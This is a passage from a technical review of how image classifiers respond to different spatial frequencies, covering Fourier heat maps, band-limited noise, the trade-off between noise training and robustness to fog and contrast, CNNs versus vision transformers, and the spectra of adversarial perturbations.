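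The same gratings can show where in a network a disturbance grows. Yin and colleagues measured the average distance between each layer's outputs for the original picture and for the same picture with a grating added. *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) instead adds gratings to a plain mid-grey picture and records the average response of each first-layer output. It tests only the first layer because, without a real picture, there is no meaningful pattern for later layers to respond to.

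### How visible the gratings are

Papers usually give the strength of these gratings as a norm, which says little about how they look. Yin and colleagues used $v=15.7$ for their main ImageNet map. A channel of 224 by 224 pixels has $224^2$ values, so the root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel is $15.7/224=0.070$, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The peak of a sine wave is $\sqrt2$ times its RMS value, which gives an amplitude of 0.10, or about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. On a mid-grey background of 0.5, the contrast is $0.10/0.5$, or about 20 per cent. The same calculation for the other norms they used gives:

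| Picture width | Norm per channel | RMS change | Amplitude | Contrast on mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 4 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 224 pixels | 15.7 | 0.070 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 224 pixels | 24 | 0.107 | 0.15 | 30% |
| 224 pixels | 40 | 0.179 | 0.25 | 51% |

These figures treat pixel values as if they were amounts of light. On an ordinary screen, brightness rises faster than pixel value, which roughly doubles the contrast of the weaker gratings.

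An observer whose contrast sensitivity peaks at 100 can detect a grating of 1 per cent contrast at the frequencies that people see best, so a 20 per cent grating has 20 times the threshold contrast there. The main ImageNet map is also limited to frequencies close to those. It shows only the central 63 by 63 points, so its gratings have at most 31 cycles in either direction, or about 8 cycles per degree at 60 pixels per degree.

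A standard formula for the contrast sensitivity function, due to Mannos and Sakrison, gives a rough estimate for the rest of the spectrum. As *Benchmarking Neural Image Compression with DCT-Based Spectral Diagnostics* (2026) writes it, sensitivity at $f$ cycles per degree is proportional to

$$(0.0192+0.114f)\,e^{-(0.114f)^{1.1}}$$

By this formula, sensitivity at 30 cycles per degree is about a fifth of its peak value. If the peak is 100, the threshold there is about 5 per cent contrast, so a grating at 20 per cent contrast is still visible. The formula probably overestimates sensitivity to fine patterns, since it peaks near 8 cycles per degree rather than at the 2 to 4 that Cai and colleagues give. Very fine gratings may therefore be close to threshold, but they lie outside the main map. By the formula, the coarsest gratings within the map are the hardest to see.

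The CIFAR-10 gratings are even easier to see, because their contrast is 35 per cent and the fine ones are also at frequencies that people see well in an enlarged picture.

Lowering the gratings' contrast to 1 per cent would require a norm of about 0.8 for a 224-pixel channel and 0.11 for a 32-pixel one. These are 20 and 35 times smaller than the norms in the main maps. The gratings are also large compared with typical adversarial perturbations. Over three channels, their total norm is 27 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10, whereas *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) used bounds of 3 and 1 for adversarial training on the same kinds of pictures.

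A heat map therefore shows how a network's error changes in response to plainly visible patterns, so it is not direct evidence that the network reacts to patterns people cannot see. Yin and colleagues claim only that the gratings leave a picture's content recognisable.

### Adding noise in one band

Real disturbances rarely consist of one perfect grating. To test something closer to them, researchers add random noise that contains only a chosen range of frequencies. *The Shape of Events* (2026), following a procedure by Park and Kim, starts with a pattern of random noise $\delta$, transforms it, keeps the frequencies selected by a mask $M_f$ and adds the result to the picture $x_0$:

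$$x_{\text{noise}}=x_0+\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(\delta)\odot M_f\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Low-frequency noise gently brightens and darkens large areas, while high-frequency noise looks like fine grain. Moving the mask from zero up to the Nyquist frequency gives a curve of accuracy against the centre frequency of the noise. Vision scientists also test people with band-limited noise, in a technique called critical band masking.

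Yin and colleagues varied the width of the band instead of its centre. For each channel of each CIFAR-10 picture, they filtered fresh Gaussian noise and rescaled it to a norm of 8, an RMS change of a quarter of the full pixel range. Their narrowest low-frequency band, three entries wide, contains only the mean brightness and four very coarse gratings. A wider band spreads the same energy over hundreds of components, so two points on their curve differ in both the frequencies present and the strength of each component.

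### The spectrum of a gradient

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and its gradient with respect to the picture shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise it. Krishnamachari and colleagues convert this into a sensitivity for each frequency. Let $x_f$ be the Fourier transform of a picture, so that $x=\mathcal F^{-1}(x_f)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $x_f$ is the gradient with respect to $x$, multiplied by the adjoint (the conjugate transpose) of $\mathcal F^{-1}$. If the transform is unitary, meaning that its scaling preserves the length of every vector, that adjoint is $\mathcal F$ itself:

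$$J(x_f)=\mathcal F\big(J(x)\big)$$

Here $J$ stands for the gradient. Transforming one ordinary gradient therefore gives the sensitivity to every frequency at once, and the researcher does not have to add any gratings. Krishnamachari and colleagues group the result $F$ into rings of equal distance $k$ from the centre and compute each ring's share of the power:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

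The profile averages these shares over 1,000 validation pictures. It shows which frequencies raise the loss fastest under very small changes, a range that heat maps do not usually cover. It may not predict what happens under larger changes, because the gradient varies from one picture to the next, including from a picture to its perturbed copy. The profile also does not measure overall robustness. Because the shares add up to 1, a network with half the sensitivity at every frequency would have the same profile.

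Summing the power in each ring can also mislead, because outer rings contain more components. If a gradient had equal power at every frequency, the ring at 100 cycles per image would hold about ten times as much power as the ring at 10, and the profile would seem to show a high-frequency bias. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) averages within each ring instead, which would make the same gradient's profile flat.

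Grouping frequencies into wide bands can also hide sharp differences between neighbouring frequencies. *Benchmarking Neural Image Compression* tested an image-compression network on gratings. The network reconstructed a grating of 30.5 cycles per image almost perfectly, but its output diverged at 31 and 31.5 cycles.

### The spectrum of an attack

To study disturbances larger than those the gradient describes, researchers can compute an adversarial perturbation and take its Fourier transform. Yin and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then brings the picture back within the allowed bound. They ran it on every test picture and averaged the size of the Fourier components over the perturbations that led to a wrong label. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*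 (2026) transforms each colour channel of the perturbation, divides the spectrum into octave bands and compares the share of power in each band across networks.

Yin and colleagues warn that these statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, and they blame this for many false claims about detecting adversarial examples. A calculation shows how large the effect can be. A common one-step attack with an $\ell_\infty$ bound moves every pixel up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, according to the sign of the gradient. If the gradient were a pure sine grating, the perturbation would be a square wave. By Campbell and Robson's series, the fundamental of a square wave contains $8/\pi^2$, or 81 per cent, of its energy. The other 19 per cent would be in harmonics at three times the frequency and above, even though the gradient contained none. A one-step attack with an $\ell_2$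 bound follows the gradient itself and would add no harmonics.

An attacker can restrict the search to low frequencies, so that any perturbation it finds is low-frequency. The spectrum of an attack therefore shows where one procedure succeeded against one network, but not where other successful perturbations might lie.

### Frequency information inside a network

None of these methods shows which frequencies a layer still represents. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) measured this in two versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2. All three are vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others.

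In one study, researchers took 10,000 pictures each from ImageNet and COCO and converted them to greyscale. They faded each picture out towards its borders to reduce the false frequencies that the borders cause, and divided its spectrum into 12 bands on a logarithmic scale. For each band and each of four stages in the network, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the stage's outputs, to predict the band's share of the picture's energy. They call the correlation between predicted and true shares on held-out pictures the band's accessibility.

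Information about a picture's spectrum is easiest to read out in the middle of these networks. Average accessibility was between 0.26 and 0.42 just after the networks had converted the patches into numbers, rose to between 0.71 and 0.76 halfway through, and fell to between 0.52 and 0.63 at the last layer.

The patch stage's low score may come from the probe rather than the network. Kitessa and Zhao suggest that this stage acts as a low-pass filter, but it is linear, and they averaged its output over all patches. A grating and its photographic negative have the same energy but shift a linear layer's output in opposite directions, so a linear probe can give the same energy for both only if its result doesn't depend on the grating at all. The layer could therefore preserve fine detail and still get a low score.

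They also tested whether the final step of each network loses information about particular frequencies. CLIP's last step compresses the picture's description to fewer numbers, which makes some loss unavoidable, so they compared its loss with the average from 20 random compressions to the same size. The two differed by no more than about 0.035 in any frequency band, on a scale where 1 is a complete loss. In DINOv2, the step from an average over all patches to the single summary vector used as the output lost between 0.10 and 0.22 more than a random rotation of the same numbers. This loss was greatest at low to middle frequencies.

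Kitessa and Zhao say that their analysis is observational and does not establish causes. High accessibility means that a linear formula can estimate how much energy a band holds, but the network may not use that band to choose a label, and the layer may not preserve the exact pattern.

### Equal noise on unequal signals

The test behind a heat map adds the same energy at every frequency, but photographs contain much less energy at high frequencies. Under the $1/f$ law, a grating of fixed norm is 14 times larger relative to the photograph's own content at 56 cycles per image than at 4. A network could fail at high frequencies simply because the grating is much stronger than the image content there.

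Gratings of equal norm are a fair way to predict the effects of random pixel noise, which has equal energy at every frequency. To test whether a network gives too much weight to fine detail, it would be fairer to make the gratings weaker as the frequency rises, in proportion to the spectrum of the photographs. The resulting map could make the same network look much less fragile at high frequencies.

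### Filters, contrast and clipping

A filter with a sharp cut-off adds ripples, called ringing, beside every strong edge in a picture. The ripples appear because the filter removes frequencies that would have cancelled them. For example, the flat parts of a square wave become wavy when only the first few terms of its Fourier series are kept.

Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, tested how the shape of a filter affects people's ability to recognise filtered images. Participants saw filtered greyscale photographs very briefly and sorted them into six kinds of scene, such as beaches and offices. With a sharp cut-off, they recognised low-frequency pictures better than high-frequency ones. With a Gaussian filter set to the same cut-offs, they did better on the high-frequency pictures, probably because the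 filter is so gradual that these pictures still contain some coarse structure. With Butterworth filters, a compromise between the two, recognition did not differ significantly between low- and high-frequency pictures.

Contrast had an even larger effect. Perfetto and colleagues found that people correctly sorted 17.3 per cent of the high-frequency pictures, about what guessing among six categories would give, and 48.6 per cent of the low-frequency ones. With all the pictures at the same contrast, the figures were 53.9 and 52.3 per cent, so the apparent advantage of low frequencies had come from their higher contrast.

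Networks usually rescale their inputs, which causes a similar problem. If a network divides pixel values by 0.25, a pattern with a norm of 4 reaches the first layer with a norm of 16. Norms from two studies are comparable only if both studies measured them at the same point, either before or after rescaling.

Filtering can also lower a network's accuracy because the filtered pictures differ from the ordinary ones it was trained on, even when little information is missing, as with Jo and Bengio's random mask.

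Clipping, which resets any pixel value above the maximum of 1 to 1, can move energy from one frequency to another. If a researcher adds a fine grating with an amplitude of 0.10 to a white sky, clipping removes the bright half of each cycle and keeps the dark half. This makes the sky about 0.03 darker on average, so part of the high-frequency pattern has become a broad, low-frequency change in brightness.

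Converting to greyscale weakens patterns in which one colour rises where another falls. Krishnamachari and colleagues average the gradient's three colour channels before transforming it, which has a similar effect. A network that is very sensitive to fine colour patterns may therefore appear not to be. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) avoids this by transforming each channel separately, then averaging the sizes of the components.

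Programming errors can reverse a result. Some software stores a spectrum with low frequencies in the corners, and some stores it with low frequencies in the centre. The code for *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) combined a mask in one layout with data in the other, so its function for adding low-frequency noise added high-frequency noise, and vice versa. The error did not affect the study's conclusions because the analyses used the measured spectrum of each disturbance, not the function's name.

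### Weak networks and simple networks

A small change in output does not always mean that a network has learned a simple function. Chang and colleagues show this for a function $f$ of one variable. If a disturbance is no larger than $\varepsilon$, and $M_k$ is an upper limit on the $k$-th derivative, the output changes by at most

$$|\Delta f|\le|f'(x)|\,\varepsilon+\sum_{k=2}^{d}\frac{M_k}{k!}\,\varepsilon^k$$

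Leaving aside a remainder term, the total can be small because the function is simple, so only the first terms matter. It can also be small because all the terms are small, as in a network that has learned little and whose output hardly varies. An earlier measure of simplicity adds up the changes in a network's output as one picture is gradually blended into another. Halving all the network's outputs would halve this measure, although the network would still choose the same labels.

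Chang and colleagues propose a ratio that avoids this problem. They split pictures into low, middle and high frequencies, with boundaries at 25 and 80 per cent of the maximum. They then blend only one band of a picture into the same band of another picture, keep the rest unchanged and add up the changes in the network's score for a class. After dividing by the size of the change in the picture, they have a sensitivity $S$ for each band. The measure is

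$$\text{Ratio}=\frac{S^{\text{low}}}{S^{\text{high}}}$$

Halving the outputs now halves both sensitivities and leaves the ratio unchanged, so a generally unresponsive network no longer looks biased towards low frequencies.

The researchers tested the ratio on a CLIP network that they had trained further on CIFAR-10. They replaced its activation functions with smoother ones, which should make the network favour simpler functions. As the smoothing increased, low-frequency sensitivity fell only from 3.28 to 3.22, while high-frequency sensitivity fell from 2.06 to 1.33. The ratio therefore rose from 1.59 to 2.42, but the earlier measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. A larger network followed the same trend less regularly, with a dip that the researchers think may be a numerical artefact.

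The ratio is a better measure of relative frequency sensitivity than of simplicity. Chang and colleagues assume that responding to coarse structure is the simple solution, but the linear classifier described earlier is also simple, and it would have a very low ratio because it depends only on a very fine grating.

### Sensitive to a band without relying on it

Chang and colleagues also measured reliance and sensitivity in the same networks, and found that the two differed sharply. Averaged over five datasets, the smaller CLIP network had a sensitivity of 0.051 to high frequencies and 0.024 to low ones. But adding the high frequencies to a picture raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, and the low frequencies alone gave 41 per cent accuracy.

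The 41 per cent overstates the network's reliance on low frequencies, because it includes answers that were right by chance. Two of the datasets have only two classes, and on one of these the low frequencies gave 50.08 per cent accuracy, which is no better than chance. The low band also benefits from being added first. CIFAR-10, with ten classes, is a fairer case. Sensitivity there was similar in the two bands (0.061 for low and 0.075 for high), but the low frequencies gave 62 per cent accuracy, and adding the high ones raised it by only 1.4 percentage points.

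A network can be very sensitive to high frequencies and still lose little accuracy when they are filtered out. Sensitivity measures the response to a change of a given size, and photographs contain very little energy at high frequencies, so a network can gain almost nothing from the fine detail in an ordinary picture. An attacker or a noisy camera can add much more than that. A high-error region in a heat map therefore does not show that a network uses those frequencies to recognise objects. The network may also be vulnerable to noise at frequencies that can be filtered out with only a small drop in accuracy.

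| Method | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering test pictures | Accuracy depends on information in a band | Noise in that band would cause errors |
| Fourier heat map | Gratings of a stated strength raise the error | The network reacts to invisible patterns |
| Band-limited noise | Random disturbance in a band raises the error | The network recognises objects by that band |
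| Spectrum of the loss gradient | Tiny changes at some frequencies raise the loss faster than at others | One network is more robust than another |
| Spectrum of an attack | One attack on one network used these frequencies | Every successful attack must use them |
| Ratio of low to high sensitivity | One network is relatively more sensitive to coarse structure than another | It has learned a simpler function |
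| Linear probe of a layer | A band's energy is easy to estimate from the layer's output | The network uses that band to choose a label |

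## Why noise training helps against some corruptions and hurts against others

A common way to make a classifier tolerate noise is to add noise to its training pictures. Gaussian noise augmentation changes every pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. Ford and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in different ways and found that Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both improved accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it under fog and lowered contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent. Yin and colleagues started from this finding and proposed that the frequencies a corruption changes determine whether such training helps or hurts.

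### Which frequencies a corruption changes

Their analysis uses the spectrum of $C(X)-X$, the difference between the corrupted and original pictures, averaged over the CIFAR-10 validation set. To reduce the spectrum to one number, they pass the difference through a high-pass filter $H$ with $B=27$ and compute the share of its energy that remains:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

They average this share over all the pictures and all five severities. On a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 gratings, those that complete at least three cycles both horizontally and vertically. Pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all the gratings, so it scores about 0.71 rather than 1.

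Blur removes mostly fine detail, so many of the blurs score high. Fog and contrast changes have most of their energy at low frequencies.

Contrast belongs in the low-frequency group for an odd reason, however. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the picture's mean $\bar X$ by the same proportion. If a fraction $c$ of the contrast remains, then

$$C(X)-X=-(1-c)(X-\bar X)$$

The difference between the corrupted picture and the original is a faint negative of the original, so its energy is concentrated at low frequencies only because the original's is. The corruption reduces the amplitude of fine detail and coarse structure by the same proportion.

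### What noise training does to frequency sensitivity

Yin and colleagues made Fourier heat maps for three CIFAR-10 networks by adding gratings with a norm of 4 to the images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies, but slightly increased them at the very lowest. Training an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise had the same effect.

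The networks differed more when random noise was confined to one frequency band. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks with noise in the narrowest low-frequency band, but the other two did far better with high-frequency noise.

These tests show that noise training changes frequency sensitivity, but it could also change a network in other ways that matter for fog. Yin and colleagues therefore trained another network without noise and put a low-pass filter in front of it, so that it received only gratings of up to 7 cycles in each direction. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities, include:

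| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass input | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 86% | 85% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 90% | 96% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 95% |
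| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

The low-pass network shows the same trade-off as the noise-trained ones. It did better on noise and blur, but it lost 8 points on fog and 13 on contrast, compared with a loss of 4 on unaltered pictures. This is the best evidence in the study that frequency itself matters, because the network had never trained on noise.

A high-pass filter on ImageNet had the opposite effect. It removed only the mean brightness and the gratings with exactly horizontal or vertical bars, less than 1 per cent of the frequency components. Accuracy rose from 57 to 65 per cent under fog and from 44 to 49 per cent under reduced contrast, but fell from 45 to 40 per cent under Gaussian noise. The filter may have improved accuracy under fog partly by removing some of the fog.

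### Exceptions to the pattern

Two results don't fit this account. Brightening a picture mostly changes its mean, which is its lowest frequency, so noise training should lower accuracy more on brightened pictures than on unaltered ones. But Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy by about the same amount on brightened pictures (2.5 points) as on unaltered ones (2.6 points). Noise training should also have helped with motion blur, but the same network lost 3.6 points there.

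How much adversarial training lowers accuracy under reduced contrast is also uncertain. Yin and colleagues found a 5-point drop, smaller than their 9-point drop on unaltered pictures. Ford and colleagues' 30-point drop was for the most severe level alone, while Yin and colleagues averaged over all five levels. But Ford and colleagues' ordinary network scored higher at the most severe level than Yin and colleagues' did on average, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The harm is clearer for fog, where adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17 points.

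*PDA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found a milder version of the trade-off in VGG16, an older convolutional network, tested on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training cut its average error under noise from 46.2 to 18.1 per cent but raised its error under weather corruptions from 18.0 to 22.7 per cent. Gaussian augmentation gave errors of 16.4 per cent under noise and 20.4 per cent under weather. However, error on unaltered pictures rose at least as much as error under weather, so these averages do not show that noise training made weather corruptions especially hard for the network. The weather average also combines fog with snow, frost and brightness, which could hide a larger loss on fog.

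Stronger training noise did more damage. When Yu and colleagues quadrupled the standard deviation of the noise, VGG16's error on weather corruptions rose to 43.9 per cent, and even its error on noisy images was higher than with the milder noise. On a subset of ImageNet, training with strong Gaussian noise raised another network's error on blurred images from 67.0 to 92.6 per cent, although noise training is supposed to help with blur. This last result may be unreliable, because the paper gives two different error rates for the same network on unaltered images.

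Another, simpler explanation for the contrast results is that noise training may teach a network to ignore faint patterns of any frequency, and every pattern in a low-contrast picture is faint. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the low-pass network also did badly at low contrast.

### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency determined how well training transfers, then training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this directly by making "fog noise", which has the same average strength as fog at each frequency. They added together all the gratings $U_{i,j}$, each multiplied by a random number:

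$$n=\sum_{i,j}z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

They set each $\sigma_{i,j}$ to match the typical size of that grating in real fog differences. A network trained on this noise became less accurate under fog at every severity:

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
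| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The heat map showed that the training had made the network more robust to low-frequency gratings, as intended. So a network can improve on the low-frequency part of a heat map and still get much worse under a low-frequency corruption.

Matching the average amplitudes leaves out the phases, and so the positions of the bars. A simple model of fog shows why this matters. Suppose that fog blends the picture with a pale haze $A$, in proportion $t$:

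$$C(X)=(1-t)X+tA,\qquad C(X)-X=t(A-X)$$

The difference contains a negative copy of the picture. At a frequency where the haze is weak, each grating in the difference lines up with the same grating in the picture, with its light bars over the picture's dark bars, and partly cancels it. If $t$ is one half, the picture's grating keeps half its amplitude and a quarter of its power. A fog-noise grating of the same size has no fixed alignment with the picture's grating, so it partly cancels that grating in some training examples and strengthens it in others. On average, it raises the power at that frequency by a quarter.

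Real fog weakens the scene but leaves it orderly, so a network does well if it can still respond to faint coarse structure. Fog noise adds random blotches to a full-strength scene, and a network handles these better if it relies less on coarse structure. Learning to do so could easily weaken its response to the faint coarse structure that remains in real fog.

Random phases also destroy structure that several frequencies form together, such as the shape of a bank of haze. Fog brightens most of the scene, whereas each random number in fog noise is as likely to be negative as positive.

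Yin and colleagues also suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure, because natural images are strongest at low frequencies. This would explain why the frequency account predicts the effects of noise training well for high-frequency corruptions but poorly for low-frequency ones.

### Training on more varied pictures

Training can make a network more robust to both noise and fog. AutoAugment trains a network on a mixture of image transformations that an automated search selected for accuracy on unaltered pictures. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the benchmark, and trained a CIFAR-10 network with the rest. It did better than the ordinary network on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including noise and fog, and slightly worse on pixelated pictures. Of the three networks they compared on ImageNet, the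 AutoAugment network's heat map had the largest robust area around the lowest frequencies, but the network was still less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that variety in training helps because it covers more of the spectrum. They trained a network on a range of corruptions at once and tested it on one they had left out. Accuracy rose from 57 to 85 per cent on glass blur and from 82 to 90 per cent on contrast. It rose by only 0.6 points on fog, even though the training pictures covered both ends of the spectrum and included reduced contrast. AutoAugment, which used none of the benchmark's fog, gained almost 5 points on it.

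AugMix, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues, varies the training pictures more systematically. It passes each picture through three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating it or reducing the number of grey levels. It then averages the three results with random weights and blends this average with the original picture. A second term in the training loss penalises the network for giving different answers to the original and two altered versions. The researchers left out all noise and blur, as well as operations that overlap with the benchmark.

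AugMix cut one network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9 to 11.2 per cent, while adversarial training reduced it only to 26.2. Most of the improvement came from varying the alterations, since applying a single random chain of them to each picture reduced the error to 17.0 per cent. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues express errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. AugMix lowered this figure from 79 to 65 for Gaussian noise, from 75 to 67 for fog and from 79 to 58 for contrast. It also slightly reduced the error on unaltered pictures.

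Its heat map matches these results. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's error exceeded 80 per cent at high frequencies, but the AugMix network was much more robust at middle and high frequencies and just as robust at low ones. A network can therefore become less sensitive to fine patterns without becoming more sensitive to coarse ones.

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, argue that ordinary image transformations still miss some frequencies, and add gratings to the training pictures to fill the gap. For each colour channel $c$, they draw a random frequency $f$ and direction $\omega$, and add the resulting grating $A_{f,\omega}$ with a random strength $\sigma_c$:

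$$x^a_c=\text{Clamp}_{[0,1]}\big(x_c+\sigma_c A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big)$$

The method draws each grating's strength from an exponential distribution, so weak gratings are far more common than strong ones. It picks the frequency uniformly, so coarse gratings appear more often than they would if it picked uniformly among all the components of a spectrum.

The striped pictures look unnatural and distort the averages that batch normalisation keeps. Vaish and colleagues therefore give them their own batch normalisation layers, and train on the average of two losses, one for the striped pictures and one for the ordinary altered pictures. They compared this method with AugMax, which searches for the combination of transformations that is hardest for the network. On ImageNet, with both methods also using pictures altered by AugMix, theirs was 1.6 points more accurate than AugMax on unaltered pictures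 and 4.1 points more accurate on corrupted ones. It takes twice the computation of ordinary training, compared with eight times for AugMax.

A better heat map would be weak evidence that this method works, because the network has trained on the same kind of pattern used to make the map. Accuracy on corruptions is a fairer test, but average accuracy can rise even if accuracy on fog falls, as happened with Gaussian augmentation.

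### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A network's architecture also affects its frequency sensitivity. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, added random noise to ImageNet images one frequency band at a time. A ResNet's accuracy fell most under high-frequency noise, while a vision transformer's fell most under low-frequency noise.

They trace the difference to how each architecture combines information from different places in a picture. In a transformer's self-attention step, the output at each position is a weighted average of values from all positions:

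$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ij}V_i,\qquad w_{ij}>0,\quad \sum_i w_{ij}=1$$

Self-attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, which tends to smooth them. If the weights formed a fixed pattern that slid across the picture, they would leave a constant signal unchanged and could not amplify any frequency. Convolution kernels can have negative weights, so they can amplify fine detail. For example, the one-dimensional kernel $(-1,2,-1)$ cancels a constant signal and multiplies the finest alternating pattern by four. When Park and Kim measured the signals inside their networks, self-attention usually weakened high frequencies, except in the early layers, while the ResNet amplified them.

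The link between this mechanism and the noise results is weaker. A standard vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide represents a 224-pixel picture as a 14 by 14 grid, which cannot capture frequencies above 7 cycles per image. The network encodes finer detail in the numbers that describe each patch. Smoothing across patches does not directly remove that detail, so it cannot by itself explain why the network tolerates noise far above 7 cycles per image.

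Still, other evidence points to the same difference between architectures. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) measured accuracy on low-pass filtered ImageNet images and found that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture than transformers do. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), a plain transformer beat a ResNet on low-frequency image content but made less use of high frequencies. Three transformers with convolution-like operations or feature maps at several scales made better use of high frequencies. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that adding convolutional parts also makes a transformer less resistant to high-frequency adversarial perturbations.

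The fog-noise experiment showed that a network can respond differently to fog and to noise at the same frequencies, so tests with band noise cannot establish that transformers do worse in fog.

### Newer results and large models

*The Shape of Events*, a study from September 2026, repeated the band-noise test on convolutional networks with different training. Its main subject is a 34-layer ResNet that learned partly from photographs and partly by imitating a second network. That second network had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks out edges. The study also included networks that learned from pictures repainted in other styles, or by imitating a network trained on edge maps. The noise was centred at 95 per cent of the Nyquist frequency, or about 106 cycles per image:

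| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy with high-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 44.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 58.2% |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| Repainted pictures | 72.2% | 61.8% |
| Event camera | 69.7% | 57.5% |
| Edge maps | 71.1% | 35.6% |

Noise training and adversarial training again made networks less sensitive to fine noise. These figures cannot be compared with Park and Kim's because they depend heavily on the settings. When the researchers halved the noise and changed the frequency band from a square ring to a circular one, the losses shrank by a factor of roughly 100.

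The event-camera network does not fit the trade-off. It consistently beat the ordinary network under fog, but did about as well or worse under the four kinds of noise in ImageNet-C. Because it tolerates fine noise, the frequency account predicts that it should do better under ordinary pixel noise and worse under fog. The study's explanation is that pixel noise also disturbs the low and middle frequencies, which this network uses to find outlines. Its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures may also explain part of the deficit. The network did fall behind under severe contrast reduction, as the frequency account predicts.

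Better training can shrink such differences between networks. When the researchers retrained both networks for longer and with more varied pictures, the event-camera network's advantage under high-frequency noise fell from 17.4 points to 4.2. Comparisons between architectures are therefore hard to interpret unless the networks were trained the same way.

It is still unknown whether the trade-off persists in current large models. *The Shape of Events* tested only convolutional networks, and its detailed corruption results are for the 34-layer ResNet. Models such as CLIP and DINOv3 learn from much larger and more varied image collections, which might protect them against corruptions at both high and low frequencies, as AugMix does for smaller networks. A direct test would be to train the same large model with and without added noise, then compare the two versions on noisy and foggy images.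 Comparing two existing models would not isolate the effect of frequency sensitivity, because their data and training also differ.

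## Where adversarial perturbations lie in the spectrum

An attacker looks for the smallest change that fools a particular network, so the spectrum of an adversarial perturbation reveals something about that network. Fog, by contrast, has much the same spectrum whichever network receives the picture. The common description of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise is roughly true of ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, but much less true of networks trained on ImageNet.

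### Why fine detail can be a cheap target

The simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies a picture $x$ by a set of weights $w$, adds up the products and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total, $w\cdot x$. The smallest change in the $\ell_2$ norm that brings the total to zero is

$$\delta=-\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

This perturbation is a multiple of the weights, so its spectrum has the same shape as theirs. It lies mostly at high frequencies if the weights do.

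An invented example with two features shows why a classifier might give fine features larger weights than coarse ones. Suppose a coarse feature averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A fine feature averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both features are Gaussian and independent, they separate the classes equally well, even though the fine one is ten times smaller. The best weight for each feature is its mean in the first class divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the coarse feature and $0.1/0.01=10$ for the fine one.

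| Features used | Accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse only | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| Fine only | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Both | 92.1% | 0.20 |

Adding the fine feature raises accuracy by 8 points but makes the classifier five times easier to fool. For an average example, the smallest change that fools the classifier moves the coarse feature only from 1 to 0.98 but the fine one from 0.1 to about $-0.1$, so 99 per cent of the perturbation's energy is in the fine feature.

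This calculation depends only on how large and how informative each feature is. Frequency matters indirectly, because fine detail in photographs is faint. If every component of a photograph were equally informative relative to its own variation, the best weights under the $1/f$ law would grow in proportion to frequency. But if the fine feature had the same average in both classes, its best weight would be zero and the whole perturbation would be coarse. The predicted spectrum therefore varies between datasets, depending on how well their fine detail predicts the labels.

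### The spectrum depends on the dataset

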